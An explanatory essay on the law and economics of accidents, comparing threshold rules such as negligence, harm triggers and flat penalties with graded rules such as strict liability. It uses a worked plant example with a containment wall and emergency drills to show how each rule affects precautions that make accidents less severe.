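# Threshold and graded liability rules and their effect on the severity of harm

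## How liability puts a price on harm

Tort law lets a person who suffers harm recover money from whoever caused it. Under a threshold rule, liability jumps when an injurer crosses a line, for example by taking less care than the court requires or by causing more than a stated amount of damage, and does not vary with how far past the line the injurer goes. Under a graded rule, the payment rises continuously with the harm, the fault or the probability that the defendant caused the injury. The choice of rule affects both how much a potential injurer spends on safety and which precautions it takes. Some precautions make accidents less frequent, while others reduce only their severity, meaning the size of the harm if an accident happens. Severity matters most where a single accident can be enormous, as with a nuclear plant or, in recent legislative debates, the most capable AI models.

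In a tort case, the injured party (the plaintiff) sues the alleged injurer (the defendant). If the plaintiff wins, the defendant pays damages to the plaintiff rather than a fine to the state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, the vast majority of cases settle before trial, and the plaintiff has to show only that each element of the claim is more probable than not, a lower bar than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Damages ordinarily compensate the plaintiff for the loss. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a defendant who carelessly causes 3,000 dollars of property damage may have to pay the owner 3,000 dollars. Courts can add punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation, when the defendant behaved egregiously.

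Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care, the level of precaution the court requires. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability kept mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. American sellers of defective products also face strict liability.

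Economists study these rules mainly as a means of deterrence, because people who expect to pay for accidents have a reason to avoid them. Tort law also compensates victims, and philosophers such as Ernest Weinrib and Jules Coleman hold that it is centrally about corrective justice, the duty of one particular person to repair a wrong done to another, rather than deterrence. They do not deny that liability deters, so how a rule affects behaviour is a fair question under either account of the law's purpose.

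### Fewer accidents and smaller ones

Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner worked out much of the economic view of accidents in the 1960s and early 1970s, and John Brown gave the first formal proofs in 1973. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) sets out the model in its simplest form. A potential injurer spends x on care. An accident that does harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Society bears the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this sum.

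In Shavell's example, an accident causes a loss of 100. With no care, its probability is 15%, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, for a total cost of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total cost of 14. Moderate care is best, even though high care would mean fewer accidents, because moving from moderate to high care costs 3 more and reduces the expected loss by only 2.

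In this example every accident costs 100, so care can only reduce how often accidents happen. This is true of some accidents. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, give the example of an air crash, which a more careful pilot makes less likely but no less severe. They found that earlier work on injurers who cannot pay in full had mostly used this kind of model, and they object that in most real situations the injurer can also influence the size of the harm. Someone who makes less noise at night harms the neighbours less. A motorist who slows down has fewer collisions and less severe ones. A shipowner can reduce the likelihood and the severity of harm separately, by buying better navigation equipment to make a wreck less likely and lifeboats to save many of the people aboard if one happens.

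To cover all of these cases, the harm has to depend on care too. Society then wants the lowest value of

x + p(x)h(x).

At the best level of care, one more dollar of precaution saves exactly one dollar of expected harm. With a prime marking the change that one extra dollar of care brings about, the condition is

1 = −p′(x)h(x) − p(x)h′(x).

Both terms on the right are savings. The term −p′(x)h(x) is the gain from fewer accidents, which equals the drop in probability multiplied by the harm each avoided accident would have done. The term −p(x)h′(x) is the gain from less harmful accidents, which equals the drop in harm multiplied by the probability of an accident.

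Preventing accidents is worth less when accidents are already mild, and measures that make them milder, such as lifeboats, are worth less when accidents are already very rare. Injurers therefore need a reason to divide their spending well between the two, as well as to spend enough. A liability rule that rewards only prevention will tend to produce the wrong mix, even if injurers spend plenty.

### Marginal liability

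Suppose that an injurer pays damages D(h) after an accident that does harm h. It will choose its care to minimise its own costs, x + p(x)D(h(x)), and it will stop spending where

1 = −p′(x)D(h(x)) − p(x)D′(h(x))h′(x).

This differs from society's condition in two places. In the saving from fewer accidents, the injurer's whole bill D replaces the harm h, so the reward for making accidents rarer depends on the size of the bill. The saving from smaller accidents is multiplied by D′, the injurer's marginal liability, which is the extra amount it pays when the harm grows by one dollar. The reward for making accidents smaller therefore depends on how fast the bill grows with the harm, which a rule can get wrong even if it gets the size of the bill right.

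Under full strict liability, the injurer pays exactly the harm it causes, so D(h) = h and each extra dollar of harm adds one dollar of liability. The injurer's precaution costs plus expected liability then equal the sum that society wants to minimise. An injurer that minimises its own costs will therefore choose the best precautions without being told what they are.

The result also holds when the size of the loss depends partly on chance. In another of Shavell's examples, an accident has a 10% probability and causes a loss of 100 in 80% of cases and 500 in the other 20%, so expected harm is 18. An injurer who pays the actual loss each time expects to pay 18, and so takes any precaution that would prevent the accident for less than that. Shavell states that the conclusion also holds when care has several components and when it shifts the whole distribution of harm, rather than only the chance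 of one fixed loss. The proof for severity is therefore no harder than the proof for probability, though textbook examples seldom need it.

Shavell remarks in a footnote that incentives would also be right if courts always awarded the expected harm, regardless of the actual harm. This is correct for care that only prevents accidents, but for care that makes accidents less severe, it holds only if the court calculates expected harm based on the precautions the injurer took. If the award is instead fixed in advance, marginal liability is zero because the injurer pays the same after a mild accident as after a severe one. Spending money to make accidents milder then does nothing to reduce the injurer's liability.

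### A containment wall and emergency drills

Suppose a firm runs a plant with a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do 100 million dollars of harm. The firm can reduce the harm in two ways, neither of which changes the chance of an accident. A containment wall costs 300,000 dollars a year and cuts the harm by 60 million. Emergency drills cost 100,000 dollars a year and cut it by 20 million. A court can see whether the wall is there, but nobody outside the firm can establish afterwards how often the staff practised or how seriously they took the drills.

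| Precautions | Yearly cost of care | Harm if an accident happens | Expected harm per year | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 100 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Drills only | 100,000 | 80 million | 800,000 | 900,000 |
| Wall only | 300,000 | 40 million | 400,000 | 700,000 |
| Both | 400,000 | 20 million | 200,000 | 600,000 |

The yearly cost to society is lowest, at 600,000 dollars, when the firm takes both precautions. Under full strict liability, the firm pays for the care and for all the harm, so the last column is also its own yearly cost. It therefore builds the wall and runs the drills.

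Under strict liability, the firm's drills reduce what it pays even if the court never learns of them, because the harm that victims can prove is smaller. The court has to measure only the harm, whereas under negligence it must also observe the care taken and calculate the care that would have been best. Shavell concludes that a component of care which courts cannot observe will be at its proper level under strict liability but not under negligence, because a court cannot include it in the standard of due care. His example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror.

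Shavell mentions a real precaution similar to the wall, an extra concrete shell around a reactor core, which would limit the harm only in a catastrophe that had already ruptured the core. Treating such a precaution as a yes-or-no purchase simplifies reality only a little. Feldman and Frost (1998), in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules*, argue that many court disputes are about a yes-or-no choice, such as whether the manufacturer put the fuel tank inside the truck's frame or whether the doctor biopsied the lesion. Their model deals only with prevention, though, since any precaution in it removes the accident entirely.

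Because the precautions are all-or-nothing, the firm can make the same choice despite some error in the damages. The wall prevents 600,000 dollars of expected harm a year for 300,000, and the drills prevent 200,000 for 100,000, so each prevents harm worth twice its cost. If the firm paid 70 cents for every dollar of harm, it would still buy both. At 40 cents it would buy neither, because the wall would save it 240,000 dollars and the drills 80,000, less than they cost. When a firm can adjust its precautions little by little, any shortfall in marginal liability reduces its spending on them.

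The same figures show that prevention reduces the value of mitigation. If better inspections halved the chance of an accident to 0.5% a year, the wall would save 300,000 dollars of expected harm and the drills 100,000, which is exactly what each costs. A firm with a very low accident rate may therefore have good reason not to build the wall. Someone who knew only that the wall was missing could not tell whether the firm had chosen sensibly or did not have to pay for all the harm it might cause.

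Even with both precautions in place, 200,000 dollars of expected harm remains each year. A strictly liable firm pays for that harm, so it has reason to consider whether the plant is worth running at all, or at its present scale. Under negligence, a firm that has taken due care does not pay for it, and Shavell shows that such injurers will engage in their activity too much. The excess is small for most everyday activities but serious for those that remain dangerous even when done carefully.

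This reasoning assumes that the firm calculates rationally, that it cares only about expected costs (so that a 10% chance of paying 100,000 dollars weighs the same as a certain 10,000) and that victims can do little to protect themselves. It also assumes that damages equal the harm, which is often untrue in practice. Some victims never sue, perhaps because they cannot identify who injured them or because a lawsuit costs too much. If victims sued only half the time, the firm would expect to pay 50 cents per dollar of harm, and the wall and the drills would save it only as much as they cost. Shavell's remedy is to double the damages in the cases that reach court. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are generally less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses such as lost revenue. Awards for the death of a young child are often small, and Shavell wonders whether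 toy manufacturers have enough reason to prevent fatal accidents. A firm may also lack the money to pay. In each of these cases the firm saves less by making an accident less severe, so it has less reason to build the wall.

Liability that exceeds the harm wastes money. If the firm paid two dollars for each dollar of harm, it would take a further precaution that cost 150,000 dollars a year and cut the harm by another 10 million, even though the expected saving to society is only 100,000 dollars a year.

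### Where a threshold can sit

Full strict liability is close to a purely graded rule, since the payment rises with the harm from the first dollar to the last. Actual law has many thresholds at which liability starts, stops or changes level. These thresholds can apply to the injurer's conduct, the amount of harm, the degree of fault or the proof.

Negligence is centered on a threshold of conduct. In Shavell's numerical example, an injurer who takes no care expects to pay 15 in damages. If the court sets due care at the moderate level, an injurer who spends 3 to reach it expects to pay no damages, although the expected harm has fallen only from 15 to 10. Courts set the threshold by some weighing of risk against the burden of precaution, which Judge Learned Hand expressed as a formula.

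A threshold on the amount of harm can be a trigger or a cap. A trigger is the amount of harm at which a given liability rule begins to apply, such as a number of deaths or a dollar amount named in a statute. A cap is an amount above which marginal liability is zero, meaning the injurer pays nothing for further harm, either because the law limits the award or because the injurer's assets have run out.

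The law also sorts fault into grades, from ordinary carelessness through gross negligence and recklessness to intent, with different consequences for different grades. For example, a defendant found merely careless pays compensation, but if the court considers the conduct outrageous, it may add substantial punitive damages.

The threshold of proof applies even under strict liability, because the plaintiff still has to show that the defendant caused the harm. The plaintiff can recover full damages if the evidence makes this more than 50% likely, but otherwise recovers nothing. Under proportional liability, the graded alternative, the court multiplies the damages by the probability that the defendant caused the harm.

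A rule can have a threshold in one of these places and be graded in another. Negligence sets a threshold for conduct, but once an injurer has fallen below due care, the damages it owes rise dollar for dollar with the harm. A rule's label is therefore a poor guide to its effect on severity. That effect depends on how much less the firm would owe if it built the wall or ran the drills, given the precautions it has already taken and the harm that would still occur.

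## The negligence standard as a threshold on conduct

The best-known test for negligence comes from a barge accident. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case, a tugboat operator had carelessly rearranged the lines holding a group of barges on the Hudson River. One barge, full of flour, came loose, drifted into the propeller of another ship, sprang a slow leak and eventually sank. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept a watchman aboard, and, as Anderson recounts in *The Missing Theory of Variable Selection*, he put the question as a formula. With B for the burden of a precaution, P for the probability of harm and L for the size of the loss, a party that omits the precaution is negligent if

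B < P × L.

Severity enters the Hand formula through L. The larger the loss, the more expensive the precautions a court can demand, so a threshold on conduct can take severity into account. Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so P has to mean the drop in probability that a precaution causes, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. For a precaution that makes accidents milder, L likewise has to mean the drop in the loss. Some precautions reduce both the probability and the loss. Because the barge leaked slowly, a watchman who failed to stop it drifting might still have raised the alarm in time to save it.

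In the plant example, the containment wall and the emergency drills each prevent expected harm worth twice their cost. A firm without a wall is therefore negligent, and a court that could observe the drills would require them too. If the plant could do only a tenth as much damage, the wall would prevent 60,000 dollars of expected harm a year, less than it costs, and no court applying the formula would require it.

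### The cliff at due care

Write s for due care. An injurer that spends less than s pays for the whole harm when an accident happens, and an injurer that spends s or more pays nothing. Its expected costs are therefore

x + p(x)h(x) if x is less than s, and

x if x is s or more.

Suppose the court sets s at the level of care that minimises society's total cost, x + p(x)h(x). The injurer has no reason to spend more than s, because at s it already owes nothing. If it spends less, it bears society's total cost, which is at least s + p(s)h(s). Complying costs only s, so the injurer complies. The argument holds whether care makes accidents rarer or milder. Fennell, in *Accidents and Aggregates*, calls the sudden drop in liability at due care a cliff.

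If the court can see both the wall and the drills, the firm will provide both, as it would under strict liability. Now suppose that the court can see only the wall and requires nothing else. Without the wall, the firm expects to pay 1 million dollars a year in damages, or 900,000 for drills and damages together if it runs the drills. With the wall, it pays 300,000 and owes no damages. It therefore builds the wall, which saves it at least 600,000 dollars a year.

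That spare margin makes negligence tolerant of errors in damages. If the firm paid only 40 cents for each dollar of harm, it would take neither precaution under strict liability, but under negligence it would still build the wall, since its expected damages of 400,000 dollars would exceed the wall's price. It would stop building the wall only if damages fell below 30 cents on the dollar. Excessive damages also do little harm under negligence. At two dollars per dollar of harm, a strictly liable firm would also buy the wasteful extra measure described earlier, which costs 150,000 dollars a year and prevents only 100,000 dollars of expected harm. Under negligence, a firm with a wall would not buy it, because it would owe no damages.

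Errors in the standard matter much more. If the court fails to see that the wall is worthwhile, the firm does not build it, and an accident does 100 million dollars of harm. If the court wrongly includes the wasteful measure in due care, the firm buys it, because complying costs 450,000 dollars and the cheapest form of noncompliance costs 600,000 in precautions and damages. The firm would follow any standard that cost less than 600,000 dollars to meet. If the standard cost more than that, the firm would accept liability and choose its own precautions, as it would under strict liability, and would also run the drills.

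Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, drew from this pattern a general distinction between prices, which people pay for doing what the law permits, and sanctions, which are penalties for doing what it forbids. Strict liability is a price and negligence a sanction. *The Carrot and the Stick*, a 1985 item in the American Enterprise Institute's journal *Regulation*, summarises his reasoning. A typical sanction is more than large enough to deter most people, so moderate changes in its size or frequency have little effect on behaviour, while moving the line between permitted and forbidden conduct has a large effect. People facing a price weigh costs and benefits at the margin and respond to its size.

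Cooter therefore advises lawmakers to use sanctions where they know what behaviour is best but cannot easily measure the harm in each case, and prices where they can measure the harm but do not know what behaviour is best. Rare, severe accidents fit neither case well. A court has few past disasters from which to learn the best precautions, and the damage from a disaster can be hard to value, though the court can at least wait until it has happened.

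### What the standard leaves out

Under negligence, a firm that has built the wall gains nothing by running the drills, because it already owes no damages. Without the drills, an accident does 40 million dollars of harm instead of 20 million, and society's yearly cost is 700,000 dollars instead of 600,000. Fennell describes the range beyond due care as a flat ledge of zero liability, along which actual accident rates still differ. The severity of accidents also differs across this range, but the injurer's marginal liability is zero throughout.

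Courts also leave out precautions they could observe. Anderson asks why the court in *Carroll Towing* considered only the watchman, when the owner could have used a barge that did not leak after a collision and the other ship could have got out of the way. Anderson arranges precautions by how long before the accident someone could have taken them. A court with a short view treats the barge's design as given and judges only what people did with it. A court with a longer view also judges the design, but this can weaken the incentive to respond well once somebody else has been careless. Anderson concludes that theory alone cannot determine which view is better. The choice matters for severity because the design of a hull, a reactor's outer shell or a plant's distance from the nearest town is usually settled long before anything goes wrong.

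An accident sometimes exposes a precaution that the court could not otherwise have observed. Fennell notes that tort law judges the moment that caused the accident rather than a person's overall record. A driver who looks away for a second can be negligent even if no one could pay attention all the time. Similarly, if a poorly drilled crew opened the wrong valve during an emergency, a court might find that mistake negligent without knowing anything about the drills. The firm therefore has some reason to run good drills, but only to the extent that poor ones lead to mistakes a court can identify.

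A single standard also fits some injurers badly. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, model injurers whose costs of care differ and a court that knows only the average cost. If everyone knows the standard, injurers with a wide range of costs all choose exactly due care. For example, a second plant on difficult ground might have to pay 700,000 dollars a year for the same wall. The best plan there is to run the drills alone, at a total cost of 900,000. If the court still expects a wall, the firm builds one, because 700,000 is less than the 900,000 it would otherwise pay in drills and damages, and society's cost rises to 1.1 million.

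Finally, due care seldom covers how much of an activity people do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of careful drivers who still sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, they consider only their own enjoyment when deciding how much to drive, so they will take a trip even if it is worth less to them than the expected accident losses it causes. If the drivers run taxis, competition keeps fares down to the cost of providing the ride, which includes care but not the remaining accidents, so people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares would rise by the expected accident losses and demand would fall.

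A plant that earns 550,000 dollars a year before safety costs would stay open under negligence, because it still makes 250,000 after paying for the wall, even though its safety costs and expected harm total 700,000. It would close under strict liability, because its own costs would be 600,000 even with the best precautions. How much a firm does affects the severity of harm as well as its frequency. A plant that stores half as much dangerous material has less to release, but once a firm has met the standard for handling the material, negligence gives it no further reason to store less unless the court makes the quantity part of due care.

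Injurers may also do too little of an activity so that they stay below the level at which a court would require a costly precaution. Weil reports an example from David Gilo and Ehud Guttel. A factory can eliminate its pollution with a taller smokestack that costs 120 dollars. At low output, it earns 1,000 and causes 110 of harm, which is less than the smokestack would cost, so it is not negligent without one. At high output, it earns 1,100 and causes 130 of harm, so it would need the smokestack and would keep only 980. It therefore chooses low output. After subtracting the neighbours' losses, however, low output is worth only 890, compared with 980 for high output with the smokestack. The Hand formula takes severity into account, but the factory avoids liability by keeping its harm below the cost of the smokestack, and the neighbours bear all of that harm.

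### Paying only for the harm that due care would have prevented

Under the rule described so far, a negligent injurer pays for all the harm from an accident. Mark Grady in 1983 and Marcel Kahan in 1989 objected that this is not the law. A plaintiff has to show that the negligence caused the harm, so an injurer should not pay for harm that would have occurred even with due care.

Fennell illustrates the point with a cricket ground that has no fence. A ball flies out at a height of seven feet ten inches and kills a passer-by. An eight-foot fence would have cost 1,000 dollars and saved 1,200 in expected accident costs. The first six feet would have cost 800 and saved 1,100, while the last two would have cost 200 and saved only 100, so due care required only a six-foot fence. The club was negligent not to build one, but on Grady and Kahan's reading it owes nothing, because a six-foot fence would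 not have stopped this ball.

With this correction, an injurer that spends less than s expects to pay

p(x)h(x) − p(s)h(s),

the expected harm it creates minus the expected harm that would have remained under due care. As x approaches s, the difference shrinks to zero, so the cliff disappears. Below due care, the injurer's payment rises by exactly the extra harm that results from each reduction in care. In the plant example, leaving out the wall no longer costs the firm 1 million dollars a year in expected damages. It costs 600,000, because 40 million of the 100 million dollars of harm would have happened anyway. This is still twice the price of the wall, so the firm builds it.

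The correction therefore leaves behaviour unchanged when the standard is right, but makes a large difference when the standard is too high. The firm on difficult ground rightly leaves out its 700,000-dollar wall, because it expects to pay no more than 600,000 dollars in damages for the harm the wall would have prevented. In general, an injurer facing an excessive standard will ignore the excess, since each further dollar of care saves it less than a dollar in damages. A standard that is too low remains a problem, because the injurer still has no reason to go beyond it. The correction also shrinks the spare margin. The firm with the ordinary wall would now stop building it if damages fell below 50 cents on the dollar, the same threshold as under strict liability, rather than below 30 cents.

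The names for these rules can mislead. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014), in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*, use "threshold liability" for the corrected rule, under which liability does not jump at the threshold, and "full liability" for the rule under which it does.

Whether real injurers face a cliff depends on what courts do. Stremitzer and Tabbach accept Grady and Kahan's account of legal doctrine but observe that courts often depart from it when the cause of an accident is uncertain, awarding full damages if they cannot rule out that negligence caused the harm. They regard such uncertainty as normal, which would leave the cliff in place much of the time. Where a precaution affects severity, the court must also decide how much of the damage the wall would have prevented, even if it is certain that the accident would have happened with or without the wall. The cliff disappears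 if the court carefully divides the damage into 60 million and 40 million dollars, but remains if it awards the full 100 million. Even the careful division does not reward drills, since a firm that has built the wall owes nothing whether or not courts divide the damage.

### When nobody is sure where the line is

An injurer seldom knows exactly what a court will require, or how accurately it will judge the care taken. Let q(x) be the chance that a court finds negligence after an accident, which falls as care rises. If a negligent injurer pays for all the harm, its expected cost is

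x + q(x)p(x)h(x).

Liability no longer drops to zero at a known level of care, and this uncertainty has two opposing effects. Because q, the probability of being held liable, is less than one, preventing a dollar of harm saves the injurer less than a dollar, which discourages care. But taking more care also reduces q, which encourages care because the injurer benefits from a better chance of avoiding liability, although society does not. Richard Craswell and John Calfee analysed these effects in the 1980s. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci summarise their result: people may exceed the expected standard to reduce the chance of a sanction, but high uncertainty can weaken incentives so much that people fall short of it. Johnston (1991) likewise warned in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process* that vague balancing tests can deter too little as well as too much.

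Suppose the firm has its wall but does not know whether the court will also expect the wasteful 150,000-dollar measure, which would cut the harm by another 10 million. It estimates a 60% chance that a court would find it negligent without the measure and a 10% chance with it. Its yearly cost is 540,000 dollars with the wall alone, 520,000 with the wall and the drills, and 480,000 with the wall and the wasteful measure. The firm chooses the measure because it can show it to a court, even though the drills would cost less and provide more safety. Society's total cost rises to 750,000 dollars.

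Without the measure, the same 60% risk would lead the firm to run the drills, because each dollar of harm would cost it 60 cents on average and the drills are worth buying whenever that figure is above 50 cents. An uncertain standard can therefore work a little like strict liability, by giving a firm that has probably done enough some reason to make accidents less severe.

If the court is very unreliable, the firm may take no precautions. Suppose the court would find it negligent 40% of the time without the wall and 30% of the time with it, whether or not the firm ran the drills. Doing nothing would cost 400,000 dollars a year in expected damages, while building the wall would cost 420,000 including expected damages, so the firm leaves the plant unprotected.

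In Weil's simpler example of dilution, a 900-dollar precaution lowers the chance of a 100,000-dollar injury by one percentage point, so it saves 1,000 dollars of expected harm. Weil argues that an injurer will take the precaution only if it is more than 90% sure that a court would hold it liable, which he considers unrealistic. But this calculation counts only the injuries that the precaution prevents. The precaution may also help the injurer avoid liability for the injuries that still happen, and if those are common, this second saving could easily make the precaution worthwhile for an injurer who is less sure. Weil also accepts that small errors lead to too much care and large ones to too little, so the 90% figure is better read as an example of how errors can lead to too little care than as the accuracy courts need.

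American juries also make liability uncertain. In *The American Negligence Rule*, Grady (2019) argues that they often excuse conduct that clearly falls below due care, such as a driver's failure to check a blind spot or a surgeon's failure to remove every sponge. Judges used to order a new trial in many of these cases, but Grady finds that they are increasingly willing to let the verdicts stand. If so, even a clearly careless injurer cannot be certain of having to pay, so expected liability rises less sharply when conduct falls below due care, where the law relies most on that rise.

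Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci argue that uncertainty about the standard can have benefits. It smooths the sudden drop in liability at the standard, which allows injurers with high costs of care to take less of it, where a clear line would push all injurers to the same level. The firm on difficult ground might then decide against its 700,000-dollar wall. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci also suggest that injurers guess at the standard partly from their own costs of care. Those who find care cheap tend to think it is cheap for most people and so expect a court to demand more, while those who find it expensive expect a court to demand less. Both beliefs move injurers towards the care that suits them. These benefits depend on injurers differing from one another and on the uncertainty being moderate. If all injurers were alike and the standard were already right, smoothing could only make matters worse.

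### Reasonable risks left with victims

Even when a court applies the Hand formula perfectly, some accidents will happen because preventing them would cost more than it saved. Under negligence, victims bear these losses. Weil argues on economic grounds, without appealing to fairness, that this effectively subsidizes dangerous activities. He compares accident law to climate policy. A carbon tax charges emitters for the harm they do and lets them decide how to respond. A negligence rule for emissions would require someone to judge whether each engine was efficient enough, and engines that met the standard would be charged nothing for their emissions. Strict liability, in his view, is much closer to the tax.

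Part of this is Shavell's argument about activity levels. Weil adds that people also choose between safer and more dangerous ways of doing the same thing. Someone travelling across town can cycle, drive a small car or drive a large SUV, and heavier vehicles are much more likely to kill the pedestrians they hit. Courts do not ask whether an SUV was worth its extra danger to others, and Weil agrees that they should not try. Richard Posner, the formula's best-known defender, accepted a similar limit. He wrote that the formula, taken literally, would require courts to compare the safety of railways with that of canals, but he did not expect them to do so. Negligence therefore fails to address an obvious cause of severity when the more dangerous choice makes accidents more severe, as with a heavier vehicle.

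A court might make up for this by demanding more care from people who choose the more dangerous option, but Weil shows that this approach works only under special conditions. In his first example, each extra $100 of care reduces the remaining probability of injury by 1%. Someone who might cause a $20,000 injury must then spend about $6,900 on care to satisfy the formula, and someone who might cause a $50,000 injury must spend about $16,000. Victims' expected harm is $10,000 in both cases, so the injurer pays the whole cost of choosing the more dangerous option through extra care.

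In his second example, further care becomes less effective more quickly. The probability of injury after spending B dollars is

P = (1 + B/100)^(−1/2).

The table gives some of Weil's results, with care bought in steps of 100 dollars.

| Size of the possible injury | Care the formula requires | Expected harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|
| $341 | $100 | $241 |
| $1,293 | $300 | $646 |
| $2,566 | $500 | $1,048 |
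| $6,795 | $1,000 | $2,049 |

As the possible injury grows, the court demands more care, but the harm left with victims grows twice as fast as the spending on care. Someone who moves from the activity in the second row to the one in the last row spends 700 dollars more on care and imposes about 1,400 dollars more in expected harm on others, and so bears only a third of the added cost. Weil does not claim that this curve is realistic. He argues that the first example is a special case, and that on most other curves negligence gives people the wrong incentive when they choose between more and less severe dangers.

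William Landes and Posner reply that strict liability has the opposite fault. If drivers pay for every accident, pedestrians who take reasonable care have no reason to walk less or choose safer routes. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on both sides' care and the harm done can lead drivers to drive the right amount and pedestrians to walk the right amount, because each side would have to bear all the accident losses. Which rule is better therefore depends on whose activity matters more.

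Weil accepts the logic but doubts that it justifies leaving the whole loss with the victim. He proposes that where neither side was negligent, courts should divide the loss according to how much each side's choices contributed to it. This would require difficult judgments, which Weil acknowledges would often be subjective and imprecise, though he thinks decisions about negligence are too. Landes and Posner's reply is strongest where victims can easily avoid the danger, and it has little force for people who already live near the plant, whose choices hardly affect how much harm an explosion does.

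Another reply concerns people who deal with the injurer voluntarily. Shavell finds that negligence leads diners to eat out the right amount if they know the risk of food poisoning, because they weigh it along with the price of a meal. If they underestimate the risk, they eat out too much. Weil largely agrees, and would keep the Hand formula for harm to customers and employees but replace it for harm to strangers.

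The most common response to his early drafts was that courts do not really use the formula. Juries rarely have figures for B, P or L, and they consider values that are hard to express in money. Weil answers that a standard of reasonable care still involves weighing risks against burdens, and that weighing them less precisely only makes the errors larger. He also concedes that negligence may save some litigation, because people injured when no one was at fault have no reason to sue. He says that whether this saving outweighs the distortions is an empirical question.

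### Laboratory experiments

Experimenters have tested some of these predictions by having volunteers make decisions about care. In 1990, Lewis Kornhauser and Andrew Schotter compared negligence with strict liability in the textbook setting where victims can do nothing except claim damages. Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of liability rules*, studied a harder case, modelled on environmental disasters. Participants acted as firms that could invest in safety to make an accident less likely. The authorities could not observe the investment, and the firms could not always compensate the third parties they harmed. The experimenters compared investment under strict liability, negligence and no liability with the level that was best for everyone.

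An earlier version of the study by Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart (2012) reports that strict liability and negligence worked equally well, as theory predicts. Both led to more safety than no liability. But participants who faced no liability invested much more in safety than purely self-interested people would have, so liability increased investment by less than predicted. Investment also did not vary with how much a firm could afford to pay, a subject of extensive theory. The rules may have mattered less than expected because many participants were unwilling to harm strangers even when they would not have had to pay for the harm.

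Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2017) studied this unwillingness in *Laws and Norms*. Their participants chose between actions that benefited themselves but might impose losses on strangers. In one condition there was no law, in another participants were strictly liable for the harm, and in a third they paid damages only if the harmful action caused a net loss to society, which is an efficient negligence rule. The experimenters also varied whether enforcement was strong enough to deter a selfish person. Liability made people behave more considerately, and the results suggest that strict liability had the larger effect.

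The two comparisons reached different results on whether the rules are equally effective, and neither isolates severity. In the experiment by Angelova and colleagues, safety reduced only the likelihood of an accident, and Deffains and colleagues asked participants whether to take a harmful action at all. In *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021) had participants invest to reduce the size of the harm, but they compared two ways of dividing liability between firms that had jointly caused it. A direct test would give participants two precautions that reduce only the size of the loss, one that the court can see and one that it cannot, as with the wall and the drills.

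## Triggers and flat penalties tied to the size of the harm

Under negligence, whether a firm is liable depends on its conduct. A legislature can instead base liability on the harm, so that a firm owes nothing after a small accident, or owes the same sum after every accident. Courts then need not judge the firm's care, and precautions they cannot observe pose no special problem. The effect on severity depends on how the payment D(h) varies with the harm h.

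Under a trigger at K, with full liability above it,

D(h) = h if h is K or more, and 0 if h is less than K.

Under a flat penalty F,

D(h) = F for any harm above zero.

Under liability for the excess over a target T,

D(h) = h − T if h is more than T, and 0 otherwise.

Marginal liability is the slope of these payments. With a trigger, it is zero below the line and one dollar per dollar of harm above it, and the payment jumps from zero to K at the line. With a flat penalty, it is zero for every accident. Liability for the excess has the same slopes as a trigger but no jump, because the payment starts from zero at the target.

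The table applies these rules to the plant in the earlier example, where an accident without precautions causes 100 million dollars of harm, the wall cuts that harm by 60 million, and the drills cut it by 20 million. It shows the firm's annual cost of precautions plus its expected liability.

| Rule | Neither | Drills only | Wall only | Both | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at 90 million | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | Drills only |
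| Trigger at 50 million | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | Wall only |
| Flat penalty of 50 million | 500,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 900,000 | Neither |
| Excess over 20 million | 800,000 | 700,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 | Both |

With the trigger at 90 million dollars, the drills reduce the harm to 80 million, which is below the trigger, so the firm takes no further precautions. Its victims bear all 80 million. With the trigger at 50 million, the drills alone would leave the harm above the trigger and lower the firm's yearly cost by only 100,000 dollars. The wall lowers that cost by 700,000 because it reduces the harm to 40 million and ends the firm's liability. The firm therefore builds the wall and skips the drills, which would save it nothing more. Both precautions are worth buying wherever the trigger is set, but the firm buys only the cheapest way to get the harm below it.

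Under the flat penalty, neither the wall nor the drills change what the firm owes, and raising the penalty to 500 million would not alter that. A flat penalty does reward preventing accidents. Suppose inspections costing 200,000 dollars a year would halve the chance of an accident. Under the penalty of 50 million, the firm would buy them because they save it 250,000 in expected penalties, but it would still skip the wall and the drills. Society's yearly cost would be 700,000 dollars, compared with 600,000 if the firm had chosen the wall and the drills instead of the inspections.

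A trigger can also make a firm spend too much on precautions. With a trigger at 15 million dollars, a firm that has the wall and the drills is still 5 million over the line, and its yearly cost is 600,000 dollars. The wasteful measure costs 150,000 dollars a year and cuts the harm from 20 million to 10 million. Adding it lowers the firm's yearly cost to 550,000, so the firm does so, even though the cost to society rises from 600,000 to 650,000. Under liability for the excess over 15 million, the same firm would owe only for the last 5 million and would not add the measure.

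These sharp results soften when luck affects the size of an accident. If a precaution takes one dollar off the harm in every accident, then under a trigger it saves the firm, per accident, an expected

Pr(h > K) + K × f(K),

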